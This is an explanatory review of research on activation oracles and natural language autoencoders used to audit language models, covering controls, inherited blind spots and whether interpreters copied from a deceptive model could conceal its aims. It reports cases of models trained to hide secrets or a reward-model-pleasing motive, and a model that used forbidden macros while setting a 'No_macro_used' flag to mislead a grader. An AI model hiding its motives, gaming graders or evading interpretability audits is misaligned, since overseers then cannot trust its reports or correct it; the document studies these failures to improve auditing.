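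The oracles did better at explaining why a subject was about to reconsider its reasoning, but mostly by repeating nearby words. In one example, the subject was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. When the researchers replaced an algebraic check with a check of the last digit, the oracle's explanation changed to match, but the phrase "units digit" appeared in the text immediately before the activations the oracle received.

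Bauer and colleagues argue that the poor sycophancy result is largely a calibration problem. They found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On their own sycophancy task, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUC of 0.83. In the odds formula, the activation shifted the odds in the right direction, but the prior for "No" was so strong that the answer stayed the same. An auditor can correct for this by comparing scores across cases instead of taking each answer literally. But calibration can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier result was already measured by AUC and was only 0.60. The two tests also used different prompts, and the earlier one used a larger subject model.

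The oracle's performance also depends on how many activations it receives. Bauer and colleagues scored the original oracle's explanations of why Qwen3-8B was about to reconsider. The average score was 1.26 out of 5 when the oracle received one activation and 2.10 when it received 50. With 50, it did better than an ordinary Qwen3-8B that read the full text. Unsupported details became less common as the number of activations increased. More activations give the oracle more evidence to weigh against its prior, but they also make text inversion easier.

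It can also be unclear whether an oracle is reading the activations or using its own knowledge when an auditor asks about facts that the subject model withholds. Qwen3 models, for example, have learned about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but often refuse to discuss them or give false accounts. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracle's own pretraining knowledge dominated its answers on such topics. An oracle may therefore reveal the withheld facts without having found them in the activations.

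The researchers used three prompts, about Tiananmen Square, the persecution of Falun Gong practitioners and the detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. On some of them, the oracle revealed more without activations than with them. An ordinary Qwen that read the conversation did about as well as the oracle on most prompts and gave more detail on two. Training the oracle to answer questions had apparently weakened the censorship it inherited from Qwen, so it could state facts that the subject would not.

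An independent interpreter would not solve this problem. Most large language models know what happened at Tiananmen Square, so a model from another developer could also answer from its own knowledge. Different starting weights help expose guessing only when the two models would guess differently, such as when the subject makes an error that the other model doesn't, or when it learned a fact from a private fine-tuning set.

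### False claims by natural language autoencoders

An NLA receives no question, which removes one source of guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that if someone asks an oracle whether the subject represents a user as Russian, the oracle could plausibly guess "yes" from the question alone. An NLA that mentions Russian has had no such hint. When they asked an oracle a leading question about a response to a request for help with bypassing electronic locks, it invented an elaborate, unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

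NLAs make many false claims. The researchers had an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 describe activations from ordinary texts, then had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split the descriptions into checkable claims and compare each claim with the text. About 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of claims about named people, places and things and 24% of claims about specific details. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA correctly identified the subject but named a source that the text didn't mention.

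This pattern would appear if the interpreter read part of the content from the activation and filled in the rest from general knowledge. If the activation clearly indicates a royal dynasty but not a particular king, the interpreter can name the wrong king from that dynasty. The error resembles the truth, which fits the finding that most false claims were at least loosely related to the text. A copy's guesses may be especially convincing, because it would fill in details to which the subject model assigns high probability.

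The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the descriptions became more informative. The training objective gives only a weak incentive to remove false claims. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from the descriptions, deleting true ones harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated false ones, so a description that names the wrong king may still help the reconstructor by indicating the right dynasty. The differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

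The researchers had more success checking for repeated claims. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. An auditor can run this check without retraining anything, but repetition is weaker evidence when the same prior could produce the claim at every position. These measurements also cover only claims about the input text. Claims about what the subject is planning or suspects are harder to check, and their error rate may differ.

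### Changing the warm-start text

A later experiment tested how much an NLA's truthfulness depends on the text used for its warm start. The researchers trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B from the same starting weights and changed only the instructions to the Claude model that writes the warm-start text. For one version, they told Claude to make every statement false.

Another Claude model then checked the NLAs' claims about 1,000 new texts. The researchers call a claim plausible if it is true of the text, because nobody can directly observe whether it is true of the subject model's computation.

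| Warm-start text | FVE after warm start | FVE after full training | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that learned from false text ended with nearly the same reconstruction quality as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning made its claims only slightly more truthful, and it made the normal NLA's claims much less truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, found that the rate of false claims in theirs stayed roughly constant. The later experiment used a smaller model, less data and a different judge, so the two error rates are not directly comparable.

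One possible explanation is that the reconstructor learned a code. If descriptions of texts about dogs regularly mention cats, the reconstructor can learn that "cat" indicates an activation from a text about dogs. The reconstructor may also have relied mostly on a few true words. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it had to make everything else up, and the activation comes from that last position. In a side experiment, the researchers kept only the final paragraph of each warm-start description, which concerns the end of the text, and still reached an FVE of 0.67.

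Reinforcement learning easily removed other kinds of unwanted content. When every warm-start description ended with a sentence calling for Carthage's destruction, the sentence disappeared from the NLA's output in fewer than 100 training steps. A sentence that never varies gives no information about the activation and uses up some of the description's limited length. When the researchers had Claude add a love of Carthage throughout the descriptions, mentions fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. The training objective therefore removes text that doesn't help reconstruction, though it can keep false statements if they help.

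Both versions in the table started from a copy of the subject. The difference in truthfulness therefore comes from the labels, and starting from the subject's weights does not guarantee truthful descriptions. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of the starting weights. That would require training a copy and an independent model on the same warm-start text, since a change in labels could easily have a larger effect than a change in starting weights.

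### Controls, in the order to run them

The simplest control is to ask every question again without the activation and report both scores. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends this as a standard check for oracles. An interpreter that received an activation in every training example may behave oddly without one and score lower than it could by guessing, which would make the activation look more useful than it is. A stricter control is to train a second interpreter from the same starting weights on the same questions, but without activations.

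It also helps to compare the interpreter with a model that receives the text the subject read. A copy of the subject is an especially strong baseline because it recomputes nearly the same activations from that text. Bauer and colleagues trained such a model early in their project and found that it performed about as well as the oracle, but they don't consider that single run strong evidence. If the result held up, an oracle could still show whether a particular activation contains a given piece of information, but it would be no better than the text-only model for monitoring.

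The auditor can also **replace the activation with one from a different input** and keep the question the same. The interpreter was trained on inputs that contain activations, so this avoids the main weakness of the first control. If the interpreter reads the activation, its answer should change to match the new input. An unrelated input makes the test easy, because recognising the topic may be enough to pass. A harder version uses the same words in different contexts, as in the swimming-pool problem. Bauer and colleagues include a test of this kind in AObench and report a significant improvement with their new training recipe, so the result of 53 unchanged answers out of 54 may not apply to newer oracles.

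Passing even the harder version doesn't prove that an interpreter can report the subject's knowledge, because the interpreter may have recovered some of the earlier text from the activation and answered from that text.

An auditor can separate the subject's knowledge from its input by fine-tuning the subject to learn a different fact, then giving the original and edited subjects the same text. The Taboo models already allow this kind of test. If an interpreter built from Gemma-2-9B-IT answers "tree" for one Taboo model and "moon" for another when both are given the same prompt, the difference must come from the activations.

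The interpreter's starting weights must not contain the edit. The NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from a misaligned model organism would not meet this condition. The auditor should also confirm that the subject uses the new fact in its own answers, and preferably that a probe can find the fact in the activations. Otherwise, if the interpreter fails to report the fact, the reason might only be that the activations didn't contain it.

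It helps to count how often the interpreter gives the old fact as well as how often it gives the new one. Suppose a copy of the ancestor gives the new fact for 30 of 100 edits and the old fact for 60. An independent interpreter also gives the new fact for 30, but it gives the old fact for only 10, and its other answers vary. The two read the edits equally well, but the copy's errors are more misleading because most of them are the old fact, which an auditor who didn't know about the edits would expect.

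The auditor can also make the reverse edit, teaching the interpreter a fact that the subject lacks and checking whether it attributes that fact to the subject, as happened with PersonaQA-Fantasy. With either edit, fine-tuning on a few facts may make them unusually prominent in the activations, so an interpreter that finds planted facts may still miss ones that the subject learned in ordinary training.

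The copied and independent interpreters should receive the same questions and activations, and each should also go through the earlier controls. The main comparison is how much the activation adds to each interpreter's score, since their total scores also reflect their different priors.

A low score from an independent interpreter may mean that it can't read the subject's activations. When Millicent Li and colleagues trained a Ministral interpreter on Llama, it averaged 8% on the questions about currencies and similar facts, compared with 64% for the copied interpreter. They acknowledge that inadequate training may be the cause. Before using an independent interpreter to question a copy's answers, an auditor should check that it passes the easy version of the activation swap.

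The most useful items are those that both interpreters get wrong without the activation. If either one then answers correctly with the activation, its prior knowledge is unlikely to be the reason.

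## Checking for traits the interpreter cannot report because it was trained with them

The controls in the previous section check for content that an interpreter reports but that is not in the activation. An interpreter can also have blind spots, which are content in the activation that it systematically fails to report. In 2026, two groups found that activation oracles develop blind spots for unusual traits of the models that supplied their training activations. For example, an oracle trained on activations from the "moon" model may find "leaf" in another model but still miss "moon".

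By the definitions in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a monitor that reads activations can outperform one that reads the transcript only on content that is in the activations but not in the transcript. A secret that a developer fine-tuned into the subject model is content of this kind, so an interpreter that omits it loses a possible advantage of reading activations.

The cause of a blind spot also affects the choice of starting weights. An independent interpreter would avoid a blind spot that an oracle inherits through the weights, but if it trains on the same subject activations as the oracle, it could acquire a blind spot that the oracle learned from them.

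### Oracles made from a model that already has the quirk

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle on the ordinary Gemma-2-9B-IT before it read any Taboo model. They treated the gap between the two models as a handicap for the oracle. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues suspected that the gap helps, because the oracle never trains on a model that has the secret. An auditor may have no earlier checkpoint without the trait to train the oracle on, because some traits emerge during pretraining or develop gradually.

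The test used versions of OLMo-2-1B trained to have one of two quirks, a preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines. There were seven versions for each quirk. They differed in when the model learned the quirk (during its original post-training or afterwards), whether the quirk data was mixed with ordinary data, and what the model learned from (pairs of better and worse replies, example conversations, or documents describing the behaviour). All seven versions showed the quirk equally often.

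The researchers made one oracle from an Italian-food model and another from a submarine model, following the usual recipe. They made a third from an ordinary instruction-tuned OLMo checkpoint. Each oracle then read activations from all 14 quirked models as they processed generic prompts unrelated to food or submarines. One language model tried to identify each quirk from the oracle's answers, and another graded its conclusion.

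The Italian-food oracle detected the Italian-food quirk less often than the other two oracles did, regardless of how the audited model had acquired the quirk. The submarine oracle detected it about as often as the ordinary oracle did. Likewise, the submarine oracle detected the submarine quirk less often than the other two, which detected it about equally often. Each quirked oracle was therefore worse only at detecting the quirk of the model it came from.

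Fornasiere and colleagues ran the test with raw activations and again with differences between two models' activations. For an oracle made from model $A$ and an audited model $B$, the difference on text $x$ is

$$d(x) = h_B(x) - h_A(x)$$

If $A$ is an ordinary model, the subtraction leaves mainly what fine-tuning added. If the oracle was made from the audited model itself, $A$ and $B$ are the same network, so $d(x)$ is zero for every text, layer and token position, and the oracle would receive no information about the model. The usual injection formula would also be undefined, because it divides by the length of the injected vector, which is zero here. The researchers left this pairing out of the difference test.

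Subtraction also removes much of the quirk when $A$ and $B$ are two different Italian-food models. Suppose the quirk adds 3 units along some direction in $A$ and 3.4 in $B$. Subtracting leaves only 0.4 for the oracle to read. The oracle may therefore do poorly on differences because the subtraction removed the information it needed. The results with raw activations are better evidence that the oracle itself has a blind spot.

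The researchers repeated the raw-activation test with the Taboo versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT, making a separate oracle from each one. When the subject gave hints or faced demands to reveal its word, each oracle did much worse than the ordinary oracle at finding the secret of the model it came from. It also tended to do somewhat worse on other Taboo models. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest this is because all the Taboo models share the habit of keeping a secret. On prompts unrelated to the game, none of the oracles, including the ordinary one, found any secret word.

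These tests are a worst case, because every quirked oracle started from a model that fully expressed the quirk. They do not measure how well an oracle works when it starts from an early checkpoint where a trait is only beginning to form.

### Oracles that differ only in their training activations

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes a similar experiment with Qwen3-8B. The researchers made Taboo models for the words leaf, moon, wave, flag and book. "Cooperative" models give helpful clues without writing the word, while "strict" models learn to refuse requests for it. They trained some models only on the secret-word task and others on an equal mixture of that task and ordinary conversation.

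They trained a base oracle on activations from the ordinary Qwen3-8B and further oracles on activations from the Taboo models, such as the "leaf" model. The table shows how often the oracles named the exact word for cooperative subjects trained only on the secret-word task, averaged over the five words.

| What the subject was doing | Base oracle | Oracles trained on another secret | Oracle trained on the same secret |
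|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Responding to a demand for the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Responding to a request to think about the word silently | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Giving a fixed neutral reply, such as "I understand." | 68% | 4% | under 1% |
| Answering an unrelated question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's detailed results show that 94%, 71% and 35% are for hints alone, although the paper presents them as averages over all prompt types. Across the four prompt types about the secret, the averages are about 80%, 44% and 18%, so the ranking is the same.

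When the subject's replies were hints, training the oracle on a Taboo model with a different secret lowered recovery by 23 percentage points, and training it on one with the same secret lowered recovery by another 36. When the replies were fixed, they contained no clue, so the oracle had to rely more on the activations. Most of the loss in that test occurred even when the secrets were different. Training on any of these Taboo models therefore seems to have weakened the oracle's general ability to find secrets, and to have weakened it further when the secrets matched.

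The effect was much smaller in other subjects. When half of the subject's fine-tuning data was ordinary conversation, recovery from hints was 78% for the base oracle, 73% for oracles trained on another secret and 66% for those trained on the same one. For strict subjects trained only on the secret-word task, the figures were 44%, 39% and 37%. Production models usually receive much broader training than any of these Taboo models did, so a drop from 94% to 35% is probably not typical.

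### Where the word is lost

The researchers trained linear probes to identify the subject model's secret word from an oracle's internal activations. At layer 33 of 36, the probes were about 93% accurate on hints even for oracles trained on Taboo models, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers concluded that these oracles still represent the secret word but do not output it correctly.

The probe results are weaker evidence for this than they look. Each probe read an average over the tokens of the oracle's written answer. If the "leaf" oracle often answers "tree" when it reads the "leaf" model, a probe could learn to associate "tree" with that subject. Accuracy was already about 98% at layer 4, although the appendix places the injection at layer 18. If that is correct, the layer-4 activations could only have reflected the text of the prompt and answer. The training and test examples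 also came from the same ten subject models, so a probe could recognise a particular model without detecting its secret word.

A more direct measurement is to apply the oracle's output layer to its intermediate activations and rank every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the activation favours it. At layer 33, on hints from the cooperative "leaf" model, the median rank of "leaf" was 3 in the base oracle, 8,788 in the "leaf" oracle, and between 15 and 367 in the other four oracles. The word became less accessible mainly in the later layers.

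The researchers also removed the LoRA adapter's corrections from six layers at a time. Removing them from layers 18 to 23 multiplied the probability of the right word by 1.5 to 3.0 for every oracle. For "flag", the probability rose from 0.25 to about 0.73, close to the base oracle's 0.76. For "leaf", it rose only from 0.14 to about 0.29, compared with the base oracle's 0.63. Removing the corrections from the first six layers reduced the probability almost to zero, probably because the oracle needs them to read activations or follow the answer format.

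This test used 20 hints per word and paired each oracle only with the secret it had trained on, so it doesn't show whether the same removal also makes oracles better at finding other secrets. If the removal does help with other secrets, those layers may be the source of the general loss of reading ability rather than of a blind spot for one word.

Low confidence did not reliably identify the failures. On hints from the "leaf" model, the top answer had an average probability of 0.80 in the base oracle and 0.86 in the "leaf" oracle. But the probability of "leaf" itself was 0.63 in the base oracle and only 0.28 in the "leaf" oracle. An auditor who keeps only confident or repeated answers could therefore keep wrong ones.

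The researchers then trained a subject with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", and gave its activations to the existing oracles. On hints, the average probabilities of the two words were:

| Source of the oracle's training activations | "Leaf" | "Moon" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen3-8B | 0.060 | 0.320 |
| "Leaf" model | 0.011 | 0.239 |
| "Moon" model | 0.069 | 0.143 |

Every oracle received activations from the same subject, so the differences between rows come from the oracles. The "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" the lowest probability, and the "moon" oracle gave "moon" the lowest. Even the base oracle rarely gave "leaf" a high probability, so the evidence for that word is based on small probabilities. The same pattern appeared when the subject was asked to reveal its words or think about them.

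### Whether the weights or the activations cause the blind spot

In the OLMo and Gemma experiments, an oracle's starting weights and training activations came from the same quirked model, so either could have caused the blind spot. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* appears to have varied only the activations. According to its appendix, every oracle is a LoRA adapter on Qwen3-8B, and "the only difference is which subject model supplies the training activations".

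The paper is not fully consistent about which weights the oracles started from. The appendix is probably right, though only the training code could confirm it. It is more specific, and the description of the layer removals also refers to the base Qwen3-8B weights beneath each adapter. An earlier passage calls an oracle a fine-tuned copy of the subject model, which could mean that the "leaf" oracle started from the "leaf" model, but that passage summarises the method of Karvonen and colleagues.

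If this explanation is right, an ordinary Qwen3-8B became worse at reporting "leaf" just by learning to read the "leaf" model's activations. Its starting weights contained no secret and no habit of avoiding the word. A model from another family might well learn the same thing from the same activations and training answers, but this is a prediction, since neither group trained such an interpreter.

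Independent interpreters could even be more exposed to this problem than copies. A copy of the ancestor can train on the ancestor's activations and then read the subject without training on it. An independent interpreter needs a projection, and fitting that projection on the subject's activations could cancel the trait, just as fitting it on Taboo conversations could remove the "tree" component. Fitting on general text would not prevent this if the trait is present there too. The builder could fit the projection on the ancestor's activations instead, as long as the ancestor lacks the trait.

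The starting weights may still contribute to the blind spots that Fornasiere and colleagues found. An Italian-food model tends to mention Italian food unprompted. If it does this while learning to be an oracle, the training penalises the wrong answer, and the adapter may learn to suppress the topic altogether. Such suppression could not explain the Qwen3-8B results if those oracles started from an ordinary model.

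### How training could raise the threshold for reporting

Fornasiere and colleagues offer a simple account of how an oracle could learn to ignore a quirk. They split each activation into the average activation of the model used for training, $\mu$, and a part that depends on the text $x$:

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

The training answers are about the text, so they depend on $\delta(x)$. No answer ever requires the oracle to mention $\mu$, and the oracle learns to ignore it. In an Italian-food model there is another component, $q(x)$:

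$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x) + q(x)$$

This component may be stronger when the text is about food, but it is present throughout training and no answer mentions it, so the oracle learns to ignore it too.

As a simplified example, suppose that in an ordinary model, activations contain a food signal with a strength of 0 on neutral text and 4 on food text. An oracle needs a threshold above which it reports food, and the natural choice is 2, halfway between them. Now suppose a quirk adds 3 to the signal on all text.

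| Model that supplies the training activations | Neutral text | Food text | Threshold the oracle learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Model with the quirk | 3 | 7 | 5 |

An auditor gives the quirked model a neutral prompt, and the signal is 3. The oracle trained on the ordinary model reports food, because 3 is above its threshold of 2. The oracle trained on the quirked model reports nothing, because 3 is below its threshold of 5. It still recognises food text, where the signal is 7, so an ordinary accuracy test on that model would not reveal the problem.

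The halfway point is the best threshold only if neutral and food text are equally common. If the signal has a normal distribution with the same variance $\sigma^2$ for both kinds of text, the best threshold is

$$t=\frac{m_0+m_1}{2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{m_1-m_0}\ln\frac{p_0}{p_1}$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the average signals on neutral and food text, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are how common those texts are. If food text is rare, the threshold is higher. But adding 3 to both averages always raises it by exactly 3, so the quirk is hidden in the same way.

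The example also suggests that adding activations from ordinary models would not by itself fix the problem. The training data would then include neutral text at 0 and 3 and food text at 4 and 7. If all the training answers describe only the text, the oracle must still treat 3 as neutral, so its threshold must lie between 3 and 4. To learn to report the quirk, it would need some training answers that mention traits of the model itself.

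Fornasiere and colleagues offer this account only as an intuition. A real oracle has no single food signal or fixed threshold. The example also assumes that the quirk uses the same direction as ordinary food content. One easily tested prediction is that an oracle with a threshold of 5 will miss some food text in an ordinary model, where the signal reaches only 4.

The Taboo results do not fit the example exactly. If a secret added a strong signal everywhere, the base oracle should find it on unrelated prompts, but it never did. Different numbers can account for this. If the secret adds 1 on unrelated prompts and 2.5 during hints, an ordinary oracle with a threshold of 2 reports it only during hints. Training on the Taboo model's activations from unrelated text would raise the threshold to 3, and the oracle would then miss the secret during hints too. Because the numbers are so easy to adjust,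 the account has not yet been strictly tested.

Measurements in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* give some support to the idea that a constant trace of the secret causes the blind spot. The researchers compared average activations in the Taboo models and the ordinary Qwen3-8B on unrelated prompts, and ranked the vocabulary by how strongly the difference favoured each word. In cooperative models trained only on the secret-word task, four of the five secret words ranked between about 350 and 3,800, compared with about 75,000 expected by chance. When the researchers added ordinary conversation to the training data, the same words fell to between about 21,000 and 39,000, and the blind spots were much smaller.

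"Book" is an exception. It ranked only about 47,000th on unrelated prompts after training on the secret-word task alone, so it left little visible trace. Yet recovery from hints fell from 78% with oracles trained on other secrets to 45% with the "book" oracle. The ranking may miss some ways a model stores a word, or something other than a constant trace may also contribute to the drop.

### An autoencoder that revealed its starting model's hidden motive

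An NLA experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a different result. Its subject was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to do whatever it believes a reward model scores highly, a motive called reward-model sycophancy. A reward model is a network that scores replies during training.

The subject acquired this motive in two stages. First, it was trained on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which described 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and another was an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the subject to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it did so.

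The researchers started the NLA from this model and trained it on generic data that included none of the synthetic documents. The starting weights and the model that supplied the activations therefore both had the trait, as in the Italian-food experiment. The researchers first applied the NLA to nine prompts, such as "What is your hidden goal?" and a request for an omelette recipe. The NLA's descriptions at the token that opens the assistant's turn mentioned reward-model sycophancy more often as training progressed, and some named the Oxford study. These mentions also rose briefly about halfway through training, which the researchers could not explain.

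They then tested whether the NLA would help in a full audit. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the subject by talking to it and using different sets of tools. The agent succeeded if its report established that the subject knew its odd behaviours exploited documented biases in reward models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports against criteria the researchers had calibrated on 22 hand-graded examples.

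Anthropic reports that, without access to the subject's training data, agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the subject to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions of the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The NLA mainly helped agents identify the common motive behind the odd behaviours, and did not significantly increase the number of behaviours they found.

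The results depended on which layer the NLA read. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through never mentioned reward models in these tests, although they often named particular biases. An auditor who tried only the later layer could have mistaken this omission for a blind spot in the interpreter. The concept may be absent or less accessible at that layer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that earlier work also failed to find the feature at later layers.

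This experiment shows that sharing the subject's weights and training on its activations does not always hide a trait completely. The "leaf" oracle also found its secret some of the time. But the experiment does not show that the NLA had no blind spot, because the researchers did not compare it with an NLA made from an ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5. That NLA might have raised the audit success rate well above 15%, or it might have made no difference.

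### Why the autoencoder may have succeeded

The training objective could explain the difference. An oracle's training answers never mention the quirk, but an NLA has to describe whatever helps rebuild the activation, which could include the quirk.

But this objective gives no reason to describe something that never changes. Suppose that a trait adds $s$ units along one direction in a share $p$ of activations. If the description never mentions the trait, the reconstructor does best by always adding the average amount, $ps$. The remaining mean squared error is

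$$p(1-p)\,s^2$$

With $s = 3$ and $p = 0.5$, the error is 2.25, and mentioning the trait when it is present could remove that error. With $p = 1$, the error is zero because the reconstructor can always add 3 without the description. An NLA could therefore also learn to omit a trait that is present everywhere.

The reward-model motive may have avoided this problem because it was not constant. Mentions of it were most common at the token that opens the assistant's turn, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally train their NLAs on data that is about 95% ordinary text. If the motive rarely appeared in that text, neither a raised threshold nor the reconstructor's average would hide it. That would explain the different results without assuming that NLAs have any special property. The researchers could test this explanation by measuring how strongly the motive appears in the NLA's own training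 activations.

Scale and the type of trait could also matter. Claude Haiku 3.5 is a commercial model, while the models in the blind-spot experiments have between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Its motive came with related knowledge from many documents, which gives an interpreter more ways to mention it than a single secret word does. None of the experiments varies scale while keeping the trait and method fixed, so they cannot show how much scale matters.

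A more troubling possibility is that the NLA drew on knowledge in its own weights, which came from a model trained on text about the Oxford study. An activation about chocolate in a recipe might have prompted the phrase "known reward model biases" even if the subject did not represent that idea at the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that training elicited the model's latent knowledge, which is consistent with this explanation. Such recall would still have given this audit a correct lead, but it would be less useful for finding out what the subject represents at a particular moment.

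The difference between layers is some evidence that the NLAs aren't only repeating knowledge stored in their own weights. The NLAs for the later layer could have drawn on the same knowledge, but their explanations included biases without linking them to reward models. The activation therefore seems to affect whether the motive appears in the explanation, although it could be only a cue that triggers knowledge the NLA already has. To test this, the researchers could run the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5 that is also writing a recipe with chocolate. If reward-model biases still appear in the explanation, the knowledge must come from the NLA's own weights.

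*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* used NLAs that started from ordinary models and trained on ordinary activations, so recitation cannot explain its results. When these NLAs read activations from Taboo models processing identical text, they named the subject's own secret at 12% to 25% of positions and another Taboo model's secret at no more than 2.8%. An NLA can therefore find a secret that is absent from its starting weights and its training. The experiment does not show how the same NLA would perform if its starting weights or training contained the secret.

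### The missing experiment

To separate the two possible causes, researchers would need to vary the starting weights and the training activations independently and have every interpreter read the same subject. The table shows what is known for hints from the cooperative "leaf" model trained only on the secret-word task, assuming the appendix's account of the starting weights is correct.

| Starting weights | Trained on ordinary activations | Trained on another Taboo model's activations | Trained on the "leaf" model's activations |
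|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen3-8B | 90% | 49% | 14% |
| "Leaf" version of Qwen3-8B | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Model from another family | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

If an oracle that started from the "leaf" model still scored about 90% after training on ordinary activations, the starting weights alone would do little harm. If it scored much lower, training on ordinary activations would not be enough. The bottom row would show whether an independent interpreter learns the same blind spot. That interpreter might score lower throughout because it has to learn a projection, so the important comparison is between its own scores with different training activations.

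Each interpreter would need the same questions, training answers and amount of data. The researchers should also count how often each one says "leaf" when the subject has a different secret, because an interpreter that often says a word regardless of the activation could appear to have no blind spot for it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B mentioned "book" in 40% of the descriptions of subjects with other secrets.

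This would not take much computation for oracles. In the Qwen3-8B experiments, training one oracle took about 18 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. Each of the five words would need two oracles that start from the Taboo model, one trained on ordinary activations and one on same-secret activations. Those ten runs would take about 180 chip-hours. Training the independent interpreters would take additional time, depending on their size.

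A builder who has no clean ancestor can run a smaller version of this test on the model under audit by fine-tuning a copy of it to keep a known secret. The builder then makes one oracle from the original and another from the altered copy, and uses both to read the altered copy. If the oracle made from the altered copy finds the secret much less often, oracles made from the model they read tend to miss traits of that kind. The builder should then treat a report that finds nothing hidden in the original as weak evidence, because the oracle made from the original may have learned to ignore whatever the original was already hiding.

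## Judging whether a copied interpreter could inherit the subject's aims

An interpreter copied from a deceptive subject model might give misleading reports, because it starts with the same weights that made the subject deceptive. This would be worse than a blind spot, which makes an interpreter leave something out. In a blog post about *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, the researchers ask whether we can trust a fine-tuned version of a model to reveal what the original would not.

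### Blind spots and dispositions to mislead

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a subject to favour one company's products and to deny doing so, and an auditor uses an interpreter to read the subject's activations while the subject recommends a laptop. If the interpreter has a blind spot for this bias, it fails to mention the bias however the auditor phrases the question. An interpreter with a disposition to mislead can report the bias, but tends not to when the report would expose the subject. For example, it might mention the company when asked to list the topics in the activation, then answer "an impartial comparison" when asked whether the recommendation is honest.

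An inherited disposition could be a simple habit, such as avoiding one word, or it could serve a broader aim, such as preventing the developer from correcting the subject. A broader aim would be more dangerous because it could distort the interpreter's reports on anything relevant to that aim, including things that nobody trained the subject to hide.

A single missing report doesn't show whether an interpreter has a blind spot or a disposition to hide information. The results in the blog post fit a blind spot better, because the oracles apparently started from the ordinary Qwen3-8B, which had no tendency to hide the word. The post instead concludes that training an oracle on a model that hides a word "conserves the tendency to hide that word".

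The oracles' wrong answers also don't look like concealment. Cooperative Taboo models give clues while avoiding the word, so an oracle with the same habit should often answer with a close associate, such as "foliage" for "leaf". The exact and approximate recovery rates in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* imply these shares for cooperative subjects trained only on the secret-word task:

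| Oracle | Exact word | Close associate or clue | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base oracle | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Trained on another secret | 71% | 15% | 14% |
| Trained on the same secret | 35% | 16% | 49% |

Training on the same secret greatly increased the share of answers that were not even close but hardly changed the share that were close associates. An inherited habit of hinting would have mainly increased the share of close associates.

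### The worry in four premises

For a copied interpreter to mislead an auditor in this way, four things have to be true:

- **Concealment:** the subject tends to hide something about itself.
- **Persistence:** the tendency survives the changes to the weights that turn a copy of the subject into an interpreter.
- **Trigger:** the tendency takes effect when someone asks the interpreter about the subject.
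- **No correction:** the answers or rewards used to train the interpreter don't penalise the tendency enough to remove it.

Suppose an auditor gives these premises probabilities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7, each assuming that the ones before it are true. The probability that all four are true is then about 2.5%. If the subject is concealing something, the probability rises to 12.6%, which is when the auditor most needs a truthful interpreter. These numbers are invented, and the evidence for the premises is too limited to replace them with measured ones.

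Researchers can train models to conceal things. Besides the Taboo models, Karvonen and colleagues tested models that answer as if every user had the same gender but deny knowing the user's gender when asked.

Concealment is harder to establish in models without such training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training transcript in which Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". The NLA described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. The transcript shows the false variable, but the evidence about its purpose comes from the NLA.

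A model can omit something without trying to conceal it. In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to give Claude Opus 4.6 the wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

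### Whether concealment survives the interpreter's training

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive behaviour that persisted through safety training. This is a reason to take persistence seriously, but interpreter training differs from safety training because it teaches a new task with an unfamiliar kind of input and usually does not target deception.

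If the builder uses a LoRA adapter, whatever produced the concealment remains in the frozen weights. The adapter can only counteract it, though the interpreter's behaviour may still change a great deal.

Two results from copied interpreters suggest that concealment can weaken or fail to appear. In the first, training on other questions apparently weakened the censorship that the Qwen3 oracles inherited, although that was not the purpose of the training. This evidence comes from only three prompts.

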